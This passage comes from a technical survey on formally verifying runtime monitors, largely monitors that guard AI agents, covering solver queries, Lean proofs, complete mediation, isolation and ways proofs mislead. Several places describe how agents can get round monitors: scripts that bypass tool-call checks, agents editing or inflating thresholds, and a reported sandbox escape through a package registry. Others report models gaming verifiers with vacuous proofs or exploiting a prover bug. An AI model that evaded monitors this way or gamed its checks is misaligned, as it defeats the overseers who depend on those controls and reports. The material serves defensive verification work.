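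The extension lets an engineer write assumptions about the inputs and assertions about the outputs, which Z3 then checks. One monitor can trigger braking during take-off, a parachute release in flight, or a climb away from a failed landing. The assertion is that it never triggers two of these at once. Braking requires an altitude below 1 metre, the climb requires at least 10 metres, and the parachute requires more than 100, so braking cannot coincide with either of the others. Above 100 metres, the altitude conditions would allow the parachute and the climb to coincide. The parachute opens only outside the aircraft's permitted area, and the proof rules out this overlap by assuming, from the operating rules, that the aircraft never lands there.

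For a flight of known length, the tool can write out every step. For flights of any length it uses induction, with separate checks for the beginning, middle and end because default values are used at both ends. As with plain induction, the tool can reject a true assertion. Dauer and colleagues give the example of a running total that starts at 0. The next total is 0 if the last one was at most 10, and otherwise it is the last total plus an input a, which is at most 10. The total therefore stays at 0, but the tool rejects the assertion that it never exceeds 100, because the solver can assume a previous total between 91 and 100.

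Assuming that the assertion holds in more earlier states would not help here. A total of 95 stays at 95 while a is 0, so the solver can set a = 0 for any number of steps and then choose a = 10. The stronger assertion that the total is at most 10 is inductive, because any total in that range is followed by a total of 0.

The tool also found real errors. Dauer and colleagues added assertions to ten monitor specifications based on interviews with aerospace engineers. The people who wrote the specifications had tested them on flight logs and in simulation and considered them correct. Four contained errors, including a division by zero, a missing absolute value and wrong threshold comparisons. In a fifth, two sensors could both count as the more trustworthy one when their ratings were equal. Z3 answered every query within seconds, and all the assertions held after corrections.

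One of the faulty monitors warned about low fuel. Its assertion, much like the one about the alarm, was that a warning stays on once it has turned on. The solver found a counterexample because the monitor computed the fuel used instead of the fuel left, so the warnings were on with a full tank and turned off as it emptied. The proof of the corrected version assumes that every fuel reading is lower than the one before, as the sensor's documentation states. If fuel sloshing in the tank makes a reading rise slightly near a threshold, a warning can still turn off.

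Another error affected only the start of a flight. A check for a frozen sensor compared the latest readings and used 0 for any that did not exist yet. If the first real reading was also 0, the monitor immediately reported a frozen sensor. Testers would be unlikely to try that reading, but the induction has to cover the first step.

These proofs apply to the Lola specification. Dauer and colleagues treat its translation into executable code as a separate problem, for which other methods exist.

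### Checking one recorded run

A monitor can also call a solver while an agent is working. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tool interfaces. VIGIL records each tool call as an event with an action, named arguments, an output and a status. Before the next call runs, it checks the record against a policy, using one Z3 query for each statement.

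In one example, an agent prepares images for a self-driving car. It estimates the camera's motion and then uses the estimate to find moving objects. The policy requires the agent to validate an estimate before using it. Formally, for every event that uses a value x, some earlier event must validate x. The agent skips the validation, though each of its calls looks normal individually.

The query combines the recorded facts with the policy's requirement. The facts fully determine whether the requirement holds, so *unsat* means that the run broke the rule and *sat* means that it complied. This is again the reverse of a counterexample query. After *unsat*, the solver can return a smallest set of contradictory conditions, each labelled with its event, so VIGIL can identify which call to block.

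Such an answer is exact for one recorded run but gives no information about the next. VIGIL can decide prohibitions and preconditions immediately, because nothing later can undo a violation. For a rule that requires some later step, VIGIL has to wait until the run ends, so "eventually" means "before the end of this run". If the agent never stops, VIGIL never reaches a verdict on such a rule.

On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL found 69 of the 72 that broke a rule and raised false alarms on 8 of the 80 that did not. The errors that Li and colleagues give as examples came from a mistranslated rule and an incomplete record, not from the solver, Z3. In one false alarm, the language model that translates written rules into policies had dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar, so VIGIL flagged a single change. In one miss, a script created an archive and deleted the original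 without the required check in between, and neither action appeared in the record.

VIGIL also showed that NVIDIA's own skills set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. Li and colleagues call this a missing liveness specification. But a rule that would fix it, such as "at most three retries", is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it with a counter.

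### Proofs over runs of any length in Lean

In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) prove facts about a monitor with much more memory. Tether runs each of an agent's shell commands in an isolated copy of the file system, observes what the command does, and keeps the changes only if a policy permits them. It describes commands using eleven abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload.

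Tether's state includes a label for every file, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and another for the agent's context, meaning everything the agent has seen. When the agent copies a sensitive file into a report, the report becomes sensitive too. Tether would therefore let the agent upload the report before the copy but deny the same command afterwards. The label passes through any number of intermediate copies, so a single rule covers them all.

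The number of files and steps is unlimited, so bounded checking cannot cover every case. Sistla and colleagues instead wrote the policy's 24 rules in Lean, the proof language that Cedar's developers also use, and proved seven invariants by induction over sequences of actions. One invariant is that once the agent has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data, Tether denies every attempt to gain administrator rights. The theorems hold for every initial state, although some require conditions, such as that the agent has not yet seen secret data.

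Part of another invariant says that if the context's label is at most Sensitive at the start, it never becomes Secret. The step argument for this part is simple. Only two of the eleven actions, reading a file and receiving data from the network, change the context's label. Each sets it to the higher of its old value and the source's label. The policy denies both actions when the source is Secret, so the new label is at most Sensitive. The full invariant also covers the data itself, so its proof must also show that the labels still reflect the data after every copy.

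A language model writes the proofs, and Lean's small proof-checking kernel accepts or rejects them. A mistake by the language model cannot make a false theorem pass unless the kernel has a fault. If the language model cannot find a proof, it looks for a sequence of actions that breaks the invariant, and Lean checks that too. Sistla and colleagues mention Z3 as a possible alternative for this work. Their prototype executes the same Lean definitions that the theorems describe, so there is no separate hand-written model of the policy that could differ from the code. All seven theorems are safety properties, and Sistla and colleagues state that Tether cannot enforce liveness.

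The theorems take abstract actions as given, and the program that infers those actions from a real command has not been proved correct. That program is part of the trusted base, along with the operating system's kernel, the tracing tool, the isolated file system, the network proxy, and Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime. Sistla and colleagues tested the inference by generating random chains of file operations, running each chain as real commands, and comparing Tether's decisions and labels with the correct ones. This testing, and trials in which another agent tried to get past the monitor, exposed gaps in early versions, which did not handle hard links (second names for the same file). The theorems could not have revealed that fault, because they cover only the actions in the sequence and the missing actions were not in it.

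## Properties that rest on how the system is built

An invariant of a monitor's own state cannot show that every action reaches the monitor, because that depends on how engineers build the system around it. Showing this requires a structural argument, which justifies a property by the system's types, isolation or wiring rather than by a solver query about its computation. The simplest structural arguments concern a few lines of code inside the monitor.

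### Guarantees from clamps and types

Suppose the example monitor gets its score from a compiled library that is too large to encode, and the programmer adds one line after the call:

```python
s = max(0.0, min(1.0, raw))
```

This clamp keeps the score between 0 and 1 for any floating-point value the library returns, including NaN. A reader can check the bound from this line alone, as long as no later line changes s.

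A clamp can also hide a fault, because the bound query then returns *unsat* even if a programmer has mistyped the weight of *a* as 0.3. The same query on the raw value would catch the mistake, so it is worth running too if the engineer can encode that value.

An enumerated type lists every value that a result can have. This function, in Rust, chooses a response to each level:

```rust
enum Level { Low, Medium, High }

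fn response(level: Level) -> Action {
    match level {
        Level::Low => Action::Allow,
        Level::Medium => Action::Log,
        Level::High => Action::Hold,
    }
}
```

The compiler rejects the function if any level lacks a line, so a program that compiles has a response for all three. If someone later adds a `Critical` level, compilation fails until they choose a response for it. A catch-all line, `_ => Action::Allow`, removes this protection because it would allow critical actions without warning.

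The compiler checks the names of the levels but not the thresholds. When the arms of a `match` depend on conditions such as s ≥ 0.7, Rust's compiler ignores those conditions in checking that every case is covered, so it requires a catch-all. The function is then total, but a score that falls into a gap between two thresholds gets whatever level the catch-all assigns.

Python does not check this. If no case matches, its `match` statement does nothing, and the function may return `None`. A separate type checker such as mypy can report the missing case if the programmer has declared the types and the project runs the checker. The checker reads only source code, so it cannot catch a misspelled level that arrives as text from another program.

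A pure function computes its result from its arguments alone, without using a clock, a random number or stored data, so equal inputs always give equal results. An SMT solver can do little to check that a monitor's code is pure, because every function in SMT-LIB is pure. A query for one input that produces two different levels returns *unsat* unless the engineer has already noticed the hidden input and given it a variable. In Lean, ordinary functions are pure by design, and impure functions are marked by their types. In Python, engineers usually have to check purity by reading the code.

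### One definition for the monitor and its proofs

*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) builds a whole monitor from enumerated types and pure functions. The monitor watches a robot that works beside a person, and first uses the distance between them to rate the risk as safe, warning or danger. Excessive speed raises the rating to at least warning, excessive contact force raises it to at least danger, and an emergency signal sets it to emergency. A policy lists the permitted actions for each rating. All four actions, including continuing as normal, are permitted when the rating is safe, but only an emergency stop is permitted when it is emergency. The monitor picks the mildest permitted action.

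Lean checks three main theorems, for every set of thresholds and every state of the robot:

- The policy permits the chosen action.
- The robot continues as normal only if the rating is safe.
- No permitted action is milder than the chosen one.

As in Tether, the monitor runs the same Lean definitions that appear in the theorems, so it needs no separate model.

The three theorems are weaker than they may sound, because they follow from a policy table with four rows and none of them involves a distance or a force. A monitor that rated every state as safe would satisfy all three, even while the robot was crushing someone's hand. Lean also checks the ratings in seven worked scenarios. These rule out such a monitor, because a high contact force must be rated as danger, but they cover only seven states.

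The thresholds could also be set wrongly. Rashid intends the stopping distance to be shorter than the warning distance, but the theorems hold even if someone swaps the two. Nobody has connected the monitor to a robot or live sensors yet. It also judges each state separately, so it could not express the example monitor's rule about two high scores in a row.

### Every action passes through the monitor

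The standard account of this claim comes from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force. It describes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* equates "small enough" with being capable of proof. Always invoking the monitor is now known as complete mediation, one of the design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

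Anderson applied these requirements to the Honeywell HIS 635 computer. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when it was working for a user. The operating system could not itself qualify as the reference monitor because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Under Anderson's rule, any program exempt from the checks becomes part of the security mechanism and must be just as tamper-proof and open to analysis. For example, if a coding agent's test runner bypasses the monitor, it joins the trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold.

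In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider considers monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before a forbidden one. He shows that they can enforce only safety properties, and not all of those. *More Enforceable Security Policies* shows that monitors can enforce more properties if they can also suppress or insert actions.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it blocks any attempt to send in the second. This works only if the monitor's definition of "send" includes every way of sending. A coding agent can send data with `curl`, `git push`, a package installation or a few lines of Python.

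How many of these a monitor catches depends on where it is placed. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) places its monitor at the point where an agent calls its tools, so rules can refer to meaningful events such as a message from another agent. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) object in *Kairos* that complete mediation then becomes an assumption about the deployment. If the agent writes and starts a script, the script's own actions are not tool calls.

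The monitor Kairos sits outside a small virtual machine that contains the agent. The machine connects to the outside only through the working folder, the network and the user's terminal, so Kairos receives the same file operations and network requests whether the agent uses a tool call or a script. But a monitor further from the agent may have less information. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) discusses an agent that is allowed to read web pages but not submit forms. A monitor in the operating system's kernel can block a forbidden address, but encryption hides whether a request reads a page or submits a form. Kairos avoids this problem by decrypting web traffic in a proxy.

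Kairos's guarantee that every outside effect passes the monitor depends on three assumptions. The three connections must be the only ones, the host computer and the monitor must work correctly, and the company that runs the agent's language model must not collude with an attacker. Kairos needs the last assumption because it lets all traffic to that company through. If the company's service also offered web search, the agent might be able to send data out in a search query even without collusion.

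Kairos cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7% on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated attacks. This is good evidence for its rules, but the test did not cover its isolation. AgentDojo's tools exist only as objects in memory, so Hempel and colleagues replaced the virtual machine with an adapter that passes each tool call to the monitor.

Inside a single program, an automated dependency check can support the same kind of claim. Suppose only one module, the gateway, may start processes or open network connections, and it calls the monitor first. The check can reject any change in which another module imports Python's `subprocess` or `socket`. It could still miss a third-party library that opens connections internally, or code that constructs a module's name at run time and then imports it.

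### Isolation, logs and failures

Schneider also requires that the watched program cannot write to the monitor's state or its rules. For the example monitor, this means the agent cannot change the thresholds, the count of high scores or the alarm. The usual evidence is that the monitor runs as a separate process under its own user account, and that the agent's account has no permission to write to the monitor's files.

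*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor that runs in a separate process and uses permission tokens stored in Python objects marked as frozen. The separate process provides most of the protection, because code in the same process as a frozen Python object can change it with a single call.

If the thresholds are in a repository that a coding agent can edit, the agent may also be able to change them by proposing an edit, such as from 0.7 to 0.95. The next release will then install the new value without violating any file permissions. An ownership rule can require a named person to approve any change to the thresholds file, but the rule fails if the agent's account can approve its own changes or if administrators routinely skip the approval. Similarly, the claim that only a person can reset the alarm may rest on a password that the agent's account cannot read, but people sometimes leave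 passwords in a settings file in the project folder.

For logs, the claim is that nobody can alter or remove an old entry. The monitor in *Causality Laundering* uses a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. Changing an old entry breaks every later link, which makes tampering detectable but doesn't prevent it. Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute all the fingerprints, and deleting the newest entries leaves a valid, shorter chain. The argument therefore needs another premise, for example that the monitor regularly copies the latest fingerprint to a machine the agent cannot reach.

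A monitor fails closed if a crash, an error or a timeout blocks the action. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults asks for this when it bases access on permission instead of exclusion. In code, the difference can be very small:

```python
allowed = False
try:
    allowed = level(p, flagged, a) in ("low", "medium")
except Exception:
    pass
```

If `level` raises an exception or returns `None`, `allowed` stays false. If the programmer had tested for `!= "high"` instead, the missing return that the solver found at p = 0 would have let the action through.

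This code cannot help if the monitor process dies. The action then stays blocked only if the agent's tools wait for explicit permission, which depends on the tools and the network between them. A proxy that forwards traffic whenever its monitor doesn't respond would make the claim false. The simplest test is to kill the monitor during a run and see whether the next action goes ahead.

Failing closed blocks some useful work. Kairos passes doubtful actions to a second language model and treats a failed call or an unreadable answer as a refusal. Hempel and colleagues also tested a version that refuses every doubtful action, as Kairos would if the second model were down. That version completed 42.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 85.1% normally. Operators who lose that much useful work may be tempted to switch the monitor off.

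A timeout that blocks the action does not guarantee a quick answer. "Every request gets an answer within two seconds" is a safety property, but Schneider points out that no monitor can enforce a limit in seconds, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program.

### When a different query can help

A query about the scoring function cannot express the claims that the threshold stays fixed, that the monitor does not crash, or that every input reaches it, because all three are built into the encoding. In the formula, the threshold is the constant 0.7, every function returns a value, and every input has already reached the monitor. A query about the surrounding system can express some of these claims, if someone first describes that system.

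Complete mediation becomes a question of reachability once an engineer lists the system's components and the links between them. Say the agent can use a shell, and the shell can contact a package registry, a server that supplies software libraries. Each variable below is true if the agent can reach that component without passing through the monitor:

```
(declare-const shell Bool)
(declare-const registry Bool)
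(declare-const internet Bool)
(assert shell)
(assert (=> shell registry))
(assert (not internet))
(check-sat)
```

The solver returns *sat*, which is the good answer here, as it was for Horn clauses, because it means there is a set of components that includes everything the agent can reach and leaves out the internet. If the registry can also send requests to the internet, the engineer adds `(assert (=> registry internet))`, and the answer becomes *unsat* because the links now force `internet` to be true. An ordinary graph search would work just as well for three components. A solver becomes useful when links depend on conditions, such as firewall rules about addresses and ports.

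The result holds only if the list is accurate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment escaped through its package registry, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that OpenAI had tested the environment assuming that the registry only fetched packages. The agents could also make the real registry send its own requests. A proof based on OpenAI's assumption would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

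Isolation can sometimes be expressed as a query about two runs. The relevant property is non-interference, which means that changing what one part of a system does never changes another part. For the monitor, this means that two runs with the same operator settings have the same threshold at every step, whatever the agent does in each. As with monotonicity, the query compares two copies of the same code.

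Suppose a programmer wants fewer alarms from agents whose work often looks odd, and sets the threshold to 0.7 + 0.1m, where m is the running average of the scores. The query asks for two averages that give different thresholds:

```
(declare-const m1 Real)
(declare-const m2 Real)
(assert (and (<= 0.0 m1 1.0) (<= 0.0 m2 1.0)))
(assert (distinct (+ 0.7 (* 0.1 m1)) (+ 0.7 (* 0.1 m2))))
(check-sat)
```

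The solver returns *sat*, for example with averages of 0 and 1 and thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8. The agent has no permission to write to the threshold, so every check of file permissions would pass, but it can still raise the threshold by behaving suspiciously for a while. With a fixed threshold, the query is *unsat*. If the threshold depends on stored state, the engineer can prove by induction that two copies of the system always have the same threshold.

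An engineer can prove non-interference before a run, but a monitor cannot enforce exactly that property during one. As Schneider explains, whether information flows from x to y depends partly on the values y would have taken in other runs, and a monitor observes only one run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies this limit to the guardrails of language-model agents. Monitors instead enforce a stricter rule. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them, even if the script ignored what it read. Tether blocked 74 harmless runs out of 1,590, and Sistla and colleagues trace 17 of these false alarms to this treatment of reads from protected files, typically by a search command that opened every file in a folder.

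### How strict a structural argument can be

Someone used to solver proofs might object that most of this is informal. A design document may state that the monitor runs in a separate process, but nobody has derived anything from that statement. Trying to break the system doesn't supply the missing proof either. Anderson remarked that when a team of testers fails to break into a system, one can say only that its security is unknown.

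The reasoning can still be as strict as a solver proof. Rust's compiler checks every `match` mechanically, and the reachability query is itself a solver proof. David and colleagues prove a theorem in Lean about a monitor that enforces a contract, a list of permitted targets, actions, budgets and data destinations. They show that if every effect reaches the monitor in the correct form before it happens, and none can happen after a refusal, then every run obeys the contract. The theorem covers any agent, including a hostile one.

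David and colleagues separate the theorem, which Lean checks, from its transfer to a real system, which depends on those two conditions. A proof about the scoring code also has two parts, because a result about the formula holds for the program only if the two match. Both kinds of proof depend on the checking software being correct. Kang and Kim report that in 2026 Lean's developers fixed several faults that could let it accept an invalid proof, including one that an AI agent had used to "prove" a false statement.

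The objection is stronger for the premises. Differential testing can reveal that a formula does not match its program, but no test generator can produce the paths that everyone has forgotten. Engineers can at least test the premises they know about. After every release, they can use the agent's own account to try to connect without the proxy, overwrite the thresholds or read the reset password. Any successful attempt refutes the premise, but a failed one shows only that this attempt did not work.

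Another agent attacked Tether, and Sistla and colleagues closed the gaps it found. Over three versions, the attacker's success rate fell from 40% to 0%. The 0% figure comes from ten tasks with up to 15 rounds each, and it excludes actions that Tether does not model, such as database queries.

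## How a solver result can mislead

An *unsat* result can be correct and still not support the conclusion an engineer draws from it. The cause is usually the query or how the engineer reads the result, and less often the solver.

### Assumptions that rule out every case

Suppose a team wants to retune the example monitor without a new proof. The engineer makes the three weights free inputs and assumes that they are nonnegative and sum to 1. A colleague later reserves 0.1 for a fourth signal, and adds the assumption that the three weights sum to 0.9 without deleting the old one:

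```
(assert (= (+ w1 w2 w3) 1.0))
(assert (= (+ w1 w2 w3) 0.9))
(assert (> (+ (* w1 p) (* w2 r) (* w3 a)) 1.0))
(check-sat)
```

The solver returns *unsat*, but the contradiction doesn't depend on the last assertion, so the result would be the same for any other property, including the opposite one. This is a vacuous proof, one that succeeds because its assumptions rule out every case that matters.

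Running the assumptions alone exposes any contradiction between them, because that query should return *sat*. A proof can pass this check and still be vacuous. For example, if an engineer assumes p ≤ 0.75, the rule for p ≥ 0.8 with the flag up never applies, so it cannot fail. A better check combines the assumptions with the rule's condition, without requiring the rule to fail. If the solver returns *sat*, its values are a concrete case that the proof covers.

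After *unsat*, Z3 can return an unsat core, a set of assertions that contradict one another. If the core leaves out the negated property, the proof is vacuous. *ProofPulse* (2026) uses these cores to show which parts of a Dafny program's specification a proof relied on. However, the core may not be the smallest possible, so it may include the negated property even when the contradiction doesn't depend on it.

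A language model can learn to produce vacuous proofs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites a system in which one learned to satisfy a verifier by adding `assume(false)`, from which anything follows.

### A property negated the wrong way

A counterexample query has to describe a case where the property fails. For the rule that a raised flag and p ≥ 0.8 give a high level, an engineer might forget the negation and assert `(>= s 0.7)`. On correct code, the solver then returns *sat*, which shows only that some input gets a high level. A script that counts *unsat* as a pass would reject this correct code and accept badly broken code. For example, if the weight of p is mistyped as 0.05, the score never exceeds 0.55, so no input gets a high level and the solver returns *unsat*.

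A partly wrong negation is harder to notice. The bound 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 fails when s is below 0 *or* above 1, but an engineer might write:

```
(assert (and (< s 0.0) (> s 1.0)))
```

No number meets both conditions, so the answer is *unsat* for every scoring formula. The check for vacuous assumptions passes because the assumptions are consistent. A seeded fault (a mistake added on purpose) reveals the problem. If the engineer raises the weight of a to 0.3, the score can reach 1.1 and a correct query returns *sat*, but this one still returns *unsat*.

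### Unknown answers and unstable proofs

A Python script that calls Z3 might contain these lines:

```python
if solver.check() != sat:
    print("proved")
```

The script prints "proved" when Z3 returns *unknown*, for instance after a timeout. The test should be `== unsat`. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, treats it as a failure when Z3 reaches its resource limit.

This strict rule can be inconvenient, because a proof may stop working after a change that doesn't affect its meaning. *Mariposa* (2023) reports that renaming a variable can make a previously verified procedure fail verification, and that up to 5% of the queries in the projects it studied were unstable with the newest solver version at the time.

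Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, tested 60,000 query variants that differed only in the order of their assertions. On queries from bounded model checking, Z3 was unstable on 8% of a random sample and on 29% of the hard queries, those on which Z3 or cvc5 had timed out. Queries from symbolic execution, which follows single paths through a program, were almost all stable in Z3. The corresponding figures for cvc5 were 9% of the random sample and 7% of the hard queries.

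One cause affects queries with "for all" conditions, which Dafny and Verus produce in large numbers. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three conditions: f(x+1) > f(x) for all x, f(0) > 0 and f(3) < 0. To find the contradiction, the solver has to apply the first condition at x = 0, 1 and 2. Each application introduces a new term, such as f(1), which allows the next application. This chain could go on forever, so verifiers limit its length.

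When several chains led to the same term, the length Z3 recorded could depend on its search order. An irrelevant edit could therefore change the result from *unsat* to *unknown*. In a test set of 55 queries, chosen mostly for instability, a correction in Z3 5.0 reduced the number that changed this way from 27 to 4.

The improvement also shows that a solver upgrade can change which proofs succeed, so a team should record the solver's version and rerun every query after an upgrade. Automatic repair may recover a lost proof. *Cazamariposas* repaired 70% of the unstable queries it was tried on. The example monitor's queries are unlikely to be unstable because they are small and mostly have no "for all" conditions.

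### Results reported without their bound

The mistyped running average, 0.9m + 0.2s, first exceeds 1 at the seventh step. A bounded check of six steps returns *unsat*, which correctly shows that the average stays in range for those six steps, but it would be false to report that the average always stays in range.

Seven of Shashank's eleven bounded results concern a rate limiter and are not known to fail. The other four concern faulty versions of a gift-card program. Each held for every sequence of up to 10 calls but failed on longer sequences, at calls 21, 41 and 4,155, so doubling the bound to 20 would have caught none of the failures. Shashank's program had first looked for an inductive invariant for these four and found none, because none existed. A failed search for an invariant is therefore a reason to suspect a failure beyond the bound, although such searches also fail for true properties.

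### Requirements that people misread

The gift-card task also shows how a correct proof can rest on a misreading. A load of $100 or more earned a $5 bonus, the card had a $500 cap, and the program had to reject any load "that would take it over". The request didn't say whether the bonus counted towards the cap. Read literally, the rule allows a load of $495.01, even though the bonus takes the card over its cap. Three language models each wrote a program, and two others translated the rules into formulas. All five counted the bonus, so their programs and formulas rejected that load. Shashank's system certified the programs after proving that they obeyed the formulas.

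The example monitor has a similar ambiguity. The rule "two high scores in a row raise an alarm" doesn't specify what happens if a call between two high scores fails and gets no level. One engineer might restart the count, while another might ignore the failed call. If both write their reading as a formula, a solver can search for a run on which the formulas differ, and will return the sequence high, failed, high. The designer can decide whether that sequence should raise an alarm without having to read either formula.

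In a study of hardware designs, Shashank compared two language models' independent readings of the requirements. Every one of the 45 disagreements exposed a real error. Agreement was less reliable, since both models were wrong about two of the eleven requirements on which they agreed.

### Eight ways to certify a requirement falsely

Shashank's Formal Context Protocol lists eight situations in which a proof can certify a requirement that the system does not meet. For each, it checks for concrete evidence. The examples here use the example monitor.

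| Situation | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The property never applies or cannot fail | a rule about p ≥ 0.8, assuming p ≤ 0.75 | a proof that its condition never occurs, or that any program would pass |
| The assumptions exclude the system's own behaviour | assuming that the alarm is never on | a reachable state in which no input is allowed |
| The formula differs from what the requirement means | "in a row" when a call fails | a case that one reading accepts and another rejects |
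| The requirements contradict one another | "block every high" and "never block a read" | an input for which no output meets them all |
| The requirements leave a result open | no rule for a call without a level | two allowed results for the same input |
| The properties are too weak | swapping the weights of p and a breaks no bound | a changed program that behaves differently but still passes |
| The rule depends on an unverified part | a destructive command gets medium only if p ≥ 0.8 | a violation that disappears if that part meets its contract |
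| The solver or the model of the system is wrong | the formula has 0.7 and the code has 0.75 | two solvers that disagree, or a counterexample that doesn't replay |

In the hardware study, language models wrote formal assertions for four designs. Only 44 of the 98 sets meant the same as their requirement. If a team had trusted every assertion that a prover confirmed, it would have certified 56 of 244 violated requirements, or 23%. The protocol certified none of them, but it left people a lot of work because it accepted at most 31 of 104 results on correct designs without review.

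In the code study, three language models wrote programs for ten tasks. The programs passed their own test suites, which had between 18 and 745 tests each, but violated the requests in 33 places. The tests alone would have certified all 33 violations, whereas the protocol certified three, all in the gift-card task. Shashank had planted a contradiction in every request, so no program could obey all the rules. The study therefore measures whether a check detects a violation, not how often models write bad code.

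Shashank later added a third reading that deliberately takes the interpretation the first two rejected. This removed the three false certificates but also withheld 12 of the 87 correct ones. Because Shashank designed the step after seeing the failure, its success on the same tasks is weak evidence that it would work on others.

### Broken models that the checker must reject

A seeded fault can stay in the test suite permanently. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) requires every machine-checked invariant to come with broken models that the checker must reject. If a later edit makes the checker accept everything, the tests that use those models fail.

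Soni applies this to a system that runs AI agents, where an action can go ahead only if a control component has issued a single-use token for it. Instead of an SMT solver, Soni uses a checker that visits all 291 reachable states of a small model and looks for the shortest route to a violation. In one broken model, an action can bypass the control component, and the checker finds a 4-step route to this violation. It finds an 8-step route to an action that continues after a supervisor has stopped the agent, and a 5-step route to a token being used twice.

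One could also write broken models of the alarm in the example monitor. In one, the alarm goes off only after three high scores, so the query about two high scores should return *sat*. In another, a low score clears the alarm, so the query about resets should return *sat*.

These tests show that the checker can fail, but not that the model matches the running code. Soni therefore replays traces (records of what the system did) through the model, and the automated build fails if the model rejects a recorded step. For the alarm, the log would need the mode, the counter and the inputs at each step. If the process crashed and restarted with the alarm cleared, the log would contain a step that the model does not allow, and someone would have to correct the model or the code.

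Soni's model accepted a million traces and rejected a handmade one in which an action bypassed the control component. The accepted traces are weak evidence about the real system because a program generated them to be legal, and a model that accepted everything would have accepted them too. Soni also acknowledges that the proof covers only a small, bounded model and excludes the learned part that scores risk, and that all the results come from the project's own tests.

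Philipp seeded faults in the checks around a set of AI-written proof checkers. Seven of the faults were tests that could never fail, such as one that compared a file with itself. All seven went undetected until Philipp added a check for such tests. Philipp notes that seeding covers only attacks that somebody can name.

### Bugs in the solver

*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) counts 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5. Programs of this size contain bugs. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (Maltsis and Winterer, 2026) reports 135 bugs from six months of testing 27 pieces of software, including Z3 and cvc5, on randomly generated inputs. Some solver bugs make the solver return *sat* with values that do not satisfy the formula. An engineer would find such an error by running the values through the real code.

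A wrong *unsat* is more dangerous because it gives the engineer no example to run. Philipp found one in Z3's default configuration. The formula requires a set B that contains 0, is a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3} and whose union with itself has four elements. B = {0, 1, 2, 3} meets every condition, but Z3 returned *unsat* in every version Philipp tried, starting with 5.1.0. Philipp sent Z3's maintainers three reports of wrong answers on 18 November 2026. They closed all three within three days, two with a fix.

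The example monitor uses only linear arithmetic, so this bug could not affect it, but it might affect a monitor that represented its banned commands as a finite set. Unusual settings are also riskier. Fuzzers such as *Once4All* (2025) test solvers mostly in their default configuration, and two other errors that Philipp found in Z3 appear only with non-default options. *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026) recorded 6,661 runs in which a solver returned wrong values, and these runs clustered around a few option settings.

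Running each query on a second solver is an easy safeguard. Shashank repeated 1,528 of Z3's proofs with cvc5, which confirmed them all. But two solvers can have the same bug. Philipp found that Boolector and an older version of Bitwuzla both misinterpreted `let`, the SMT-LIB construct for naming part of a formula, so either could return a wrong *unsat*.

### Proof certificates

A solver can also output a proof of its result, called a certificate, which a smaller program checks. For the bound on the example score, the certificate needs only the multipliers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from the hand proof. The checker repeats the multiplication and addition, and doesn't depend on how the solver found the multipliers.

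Certificates for the true-or-false part of the search list clauses, each with the earlier clauses that justify it. Philipp gives this example:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The first step of the certificate derives the clause "x" from clauses 1 and 2. If x were false, clause 1 would make y true, and clause 2 would then be false. The second step derives a contradiction from the new clause and clauses 3 and 4. With x true, clause 3 makes y true, and clause 4 is then false. Each step lists the clauses it uses, so the checker can verify it without searching.

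Philipp extended Z3 to write certificates and had AI agents build checkers for them and prove the checkers correct. The checkers accepted certificates for all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust programs that Verus had verified. The checkers and the other steps took 1,345 seconds in total, compared with 1,405 for Verus. For one program, however, they took 545 seconds, compared with 75 for Verus. The 20 programs include the checkers and examples that guided the certificate format, so coverage may be lower for other code.

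For those queries, the proof no longer depends on Z3 being correct, but it still depends on the checkers, the compilers, the specifications and the part of Verus that translates Rust. Philipp knows of three bugs in that part, each of which can let Verus prove a false statement. In these cases, Z3's answer is correct and the certificate is valid, but the formula does not match the program.

A certificate can also prove the wrong formula. Sundance, Shah and colleagues' solver, writes a proof with every *unsat*. Philipp found that it ignores `push` and `pop` and treats all assertions in a file as a single problem. It would therefore combine "no level applies" with "two levels apply" in the partition script for the example monitor. These assertions contradict each other whatever the thresholds are, so Sundance would return *unsat* with a valid proof even if the levels had gaps and overlaps. Its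 developers plan to fix this.

Proof checkers have bugs too. One widely used checker, drat-trim, treats numbers with a leading zero as base 8, so it reads −010 as −8. Philipp used this bug to make drat-trim accept a false proof that a satisfiable formula has no solution.

Producing proofs can slow a solver considerably. Shah and colleagues gave each solver 60 seconds per query and measured the share it solved:

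| Queries | Z3 without proofs | Z3 with proofs | Sundance with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 98.0% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
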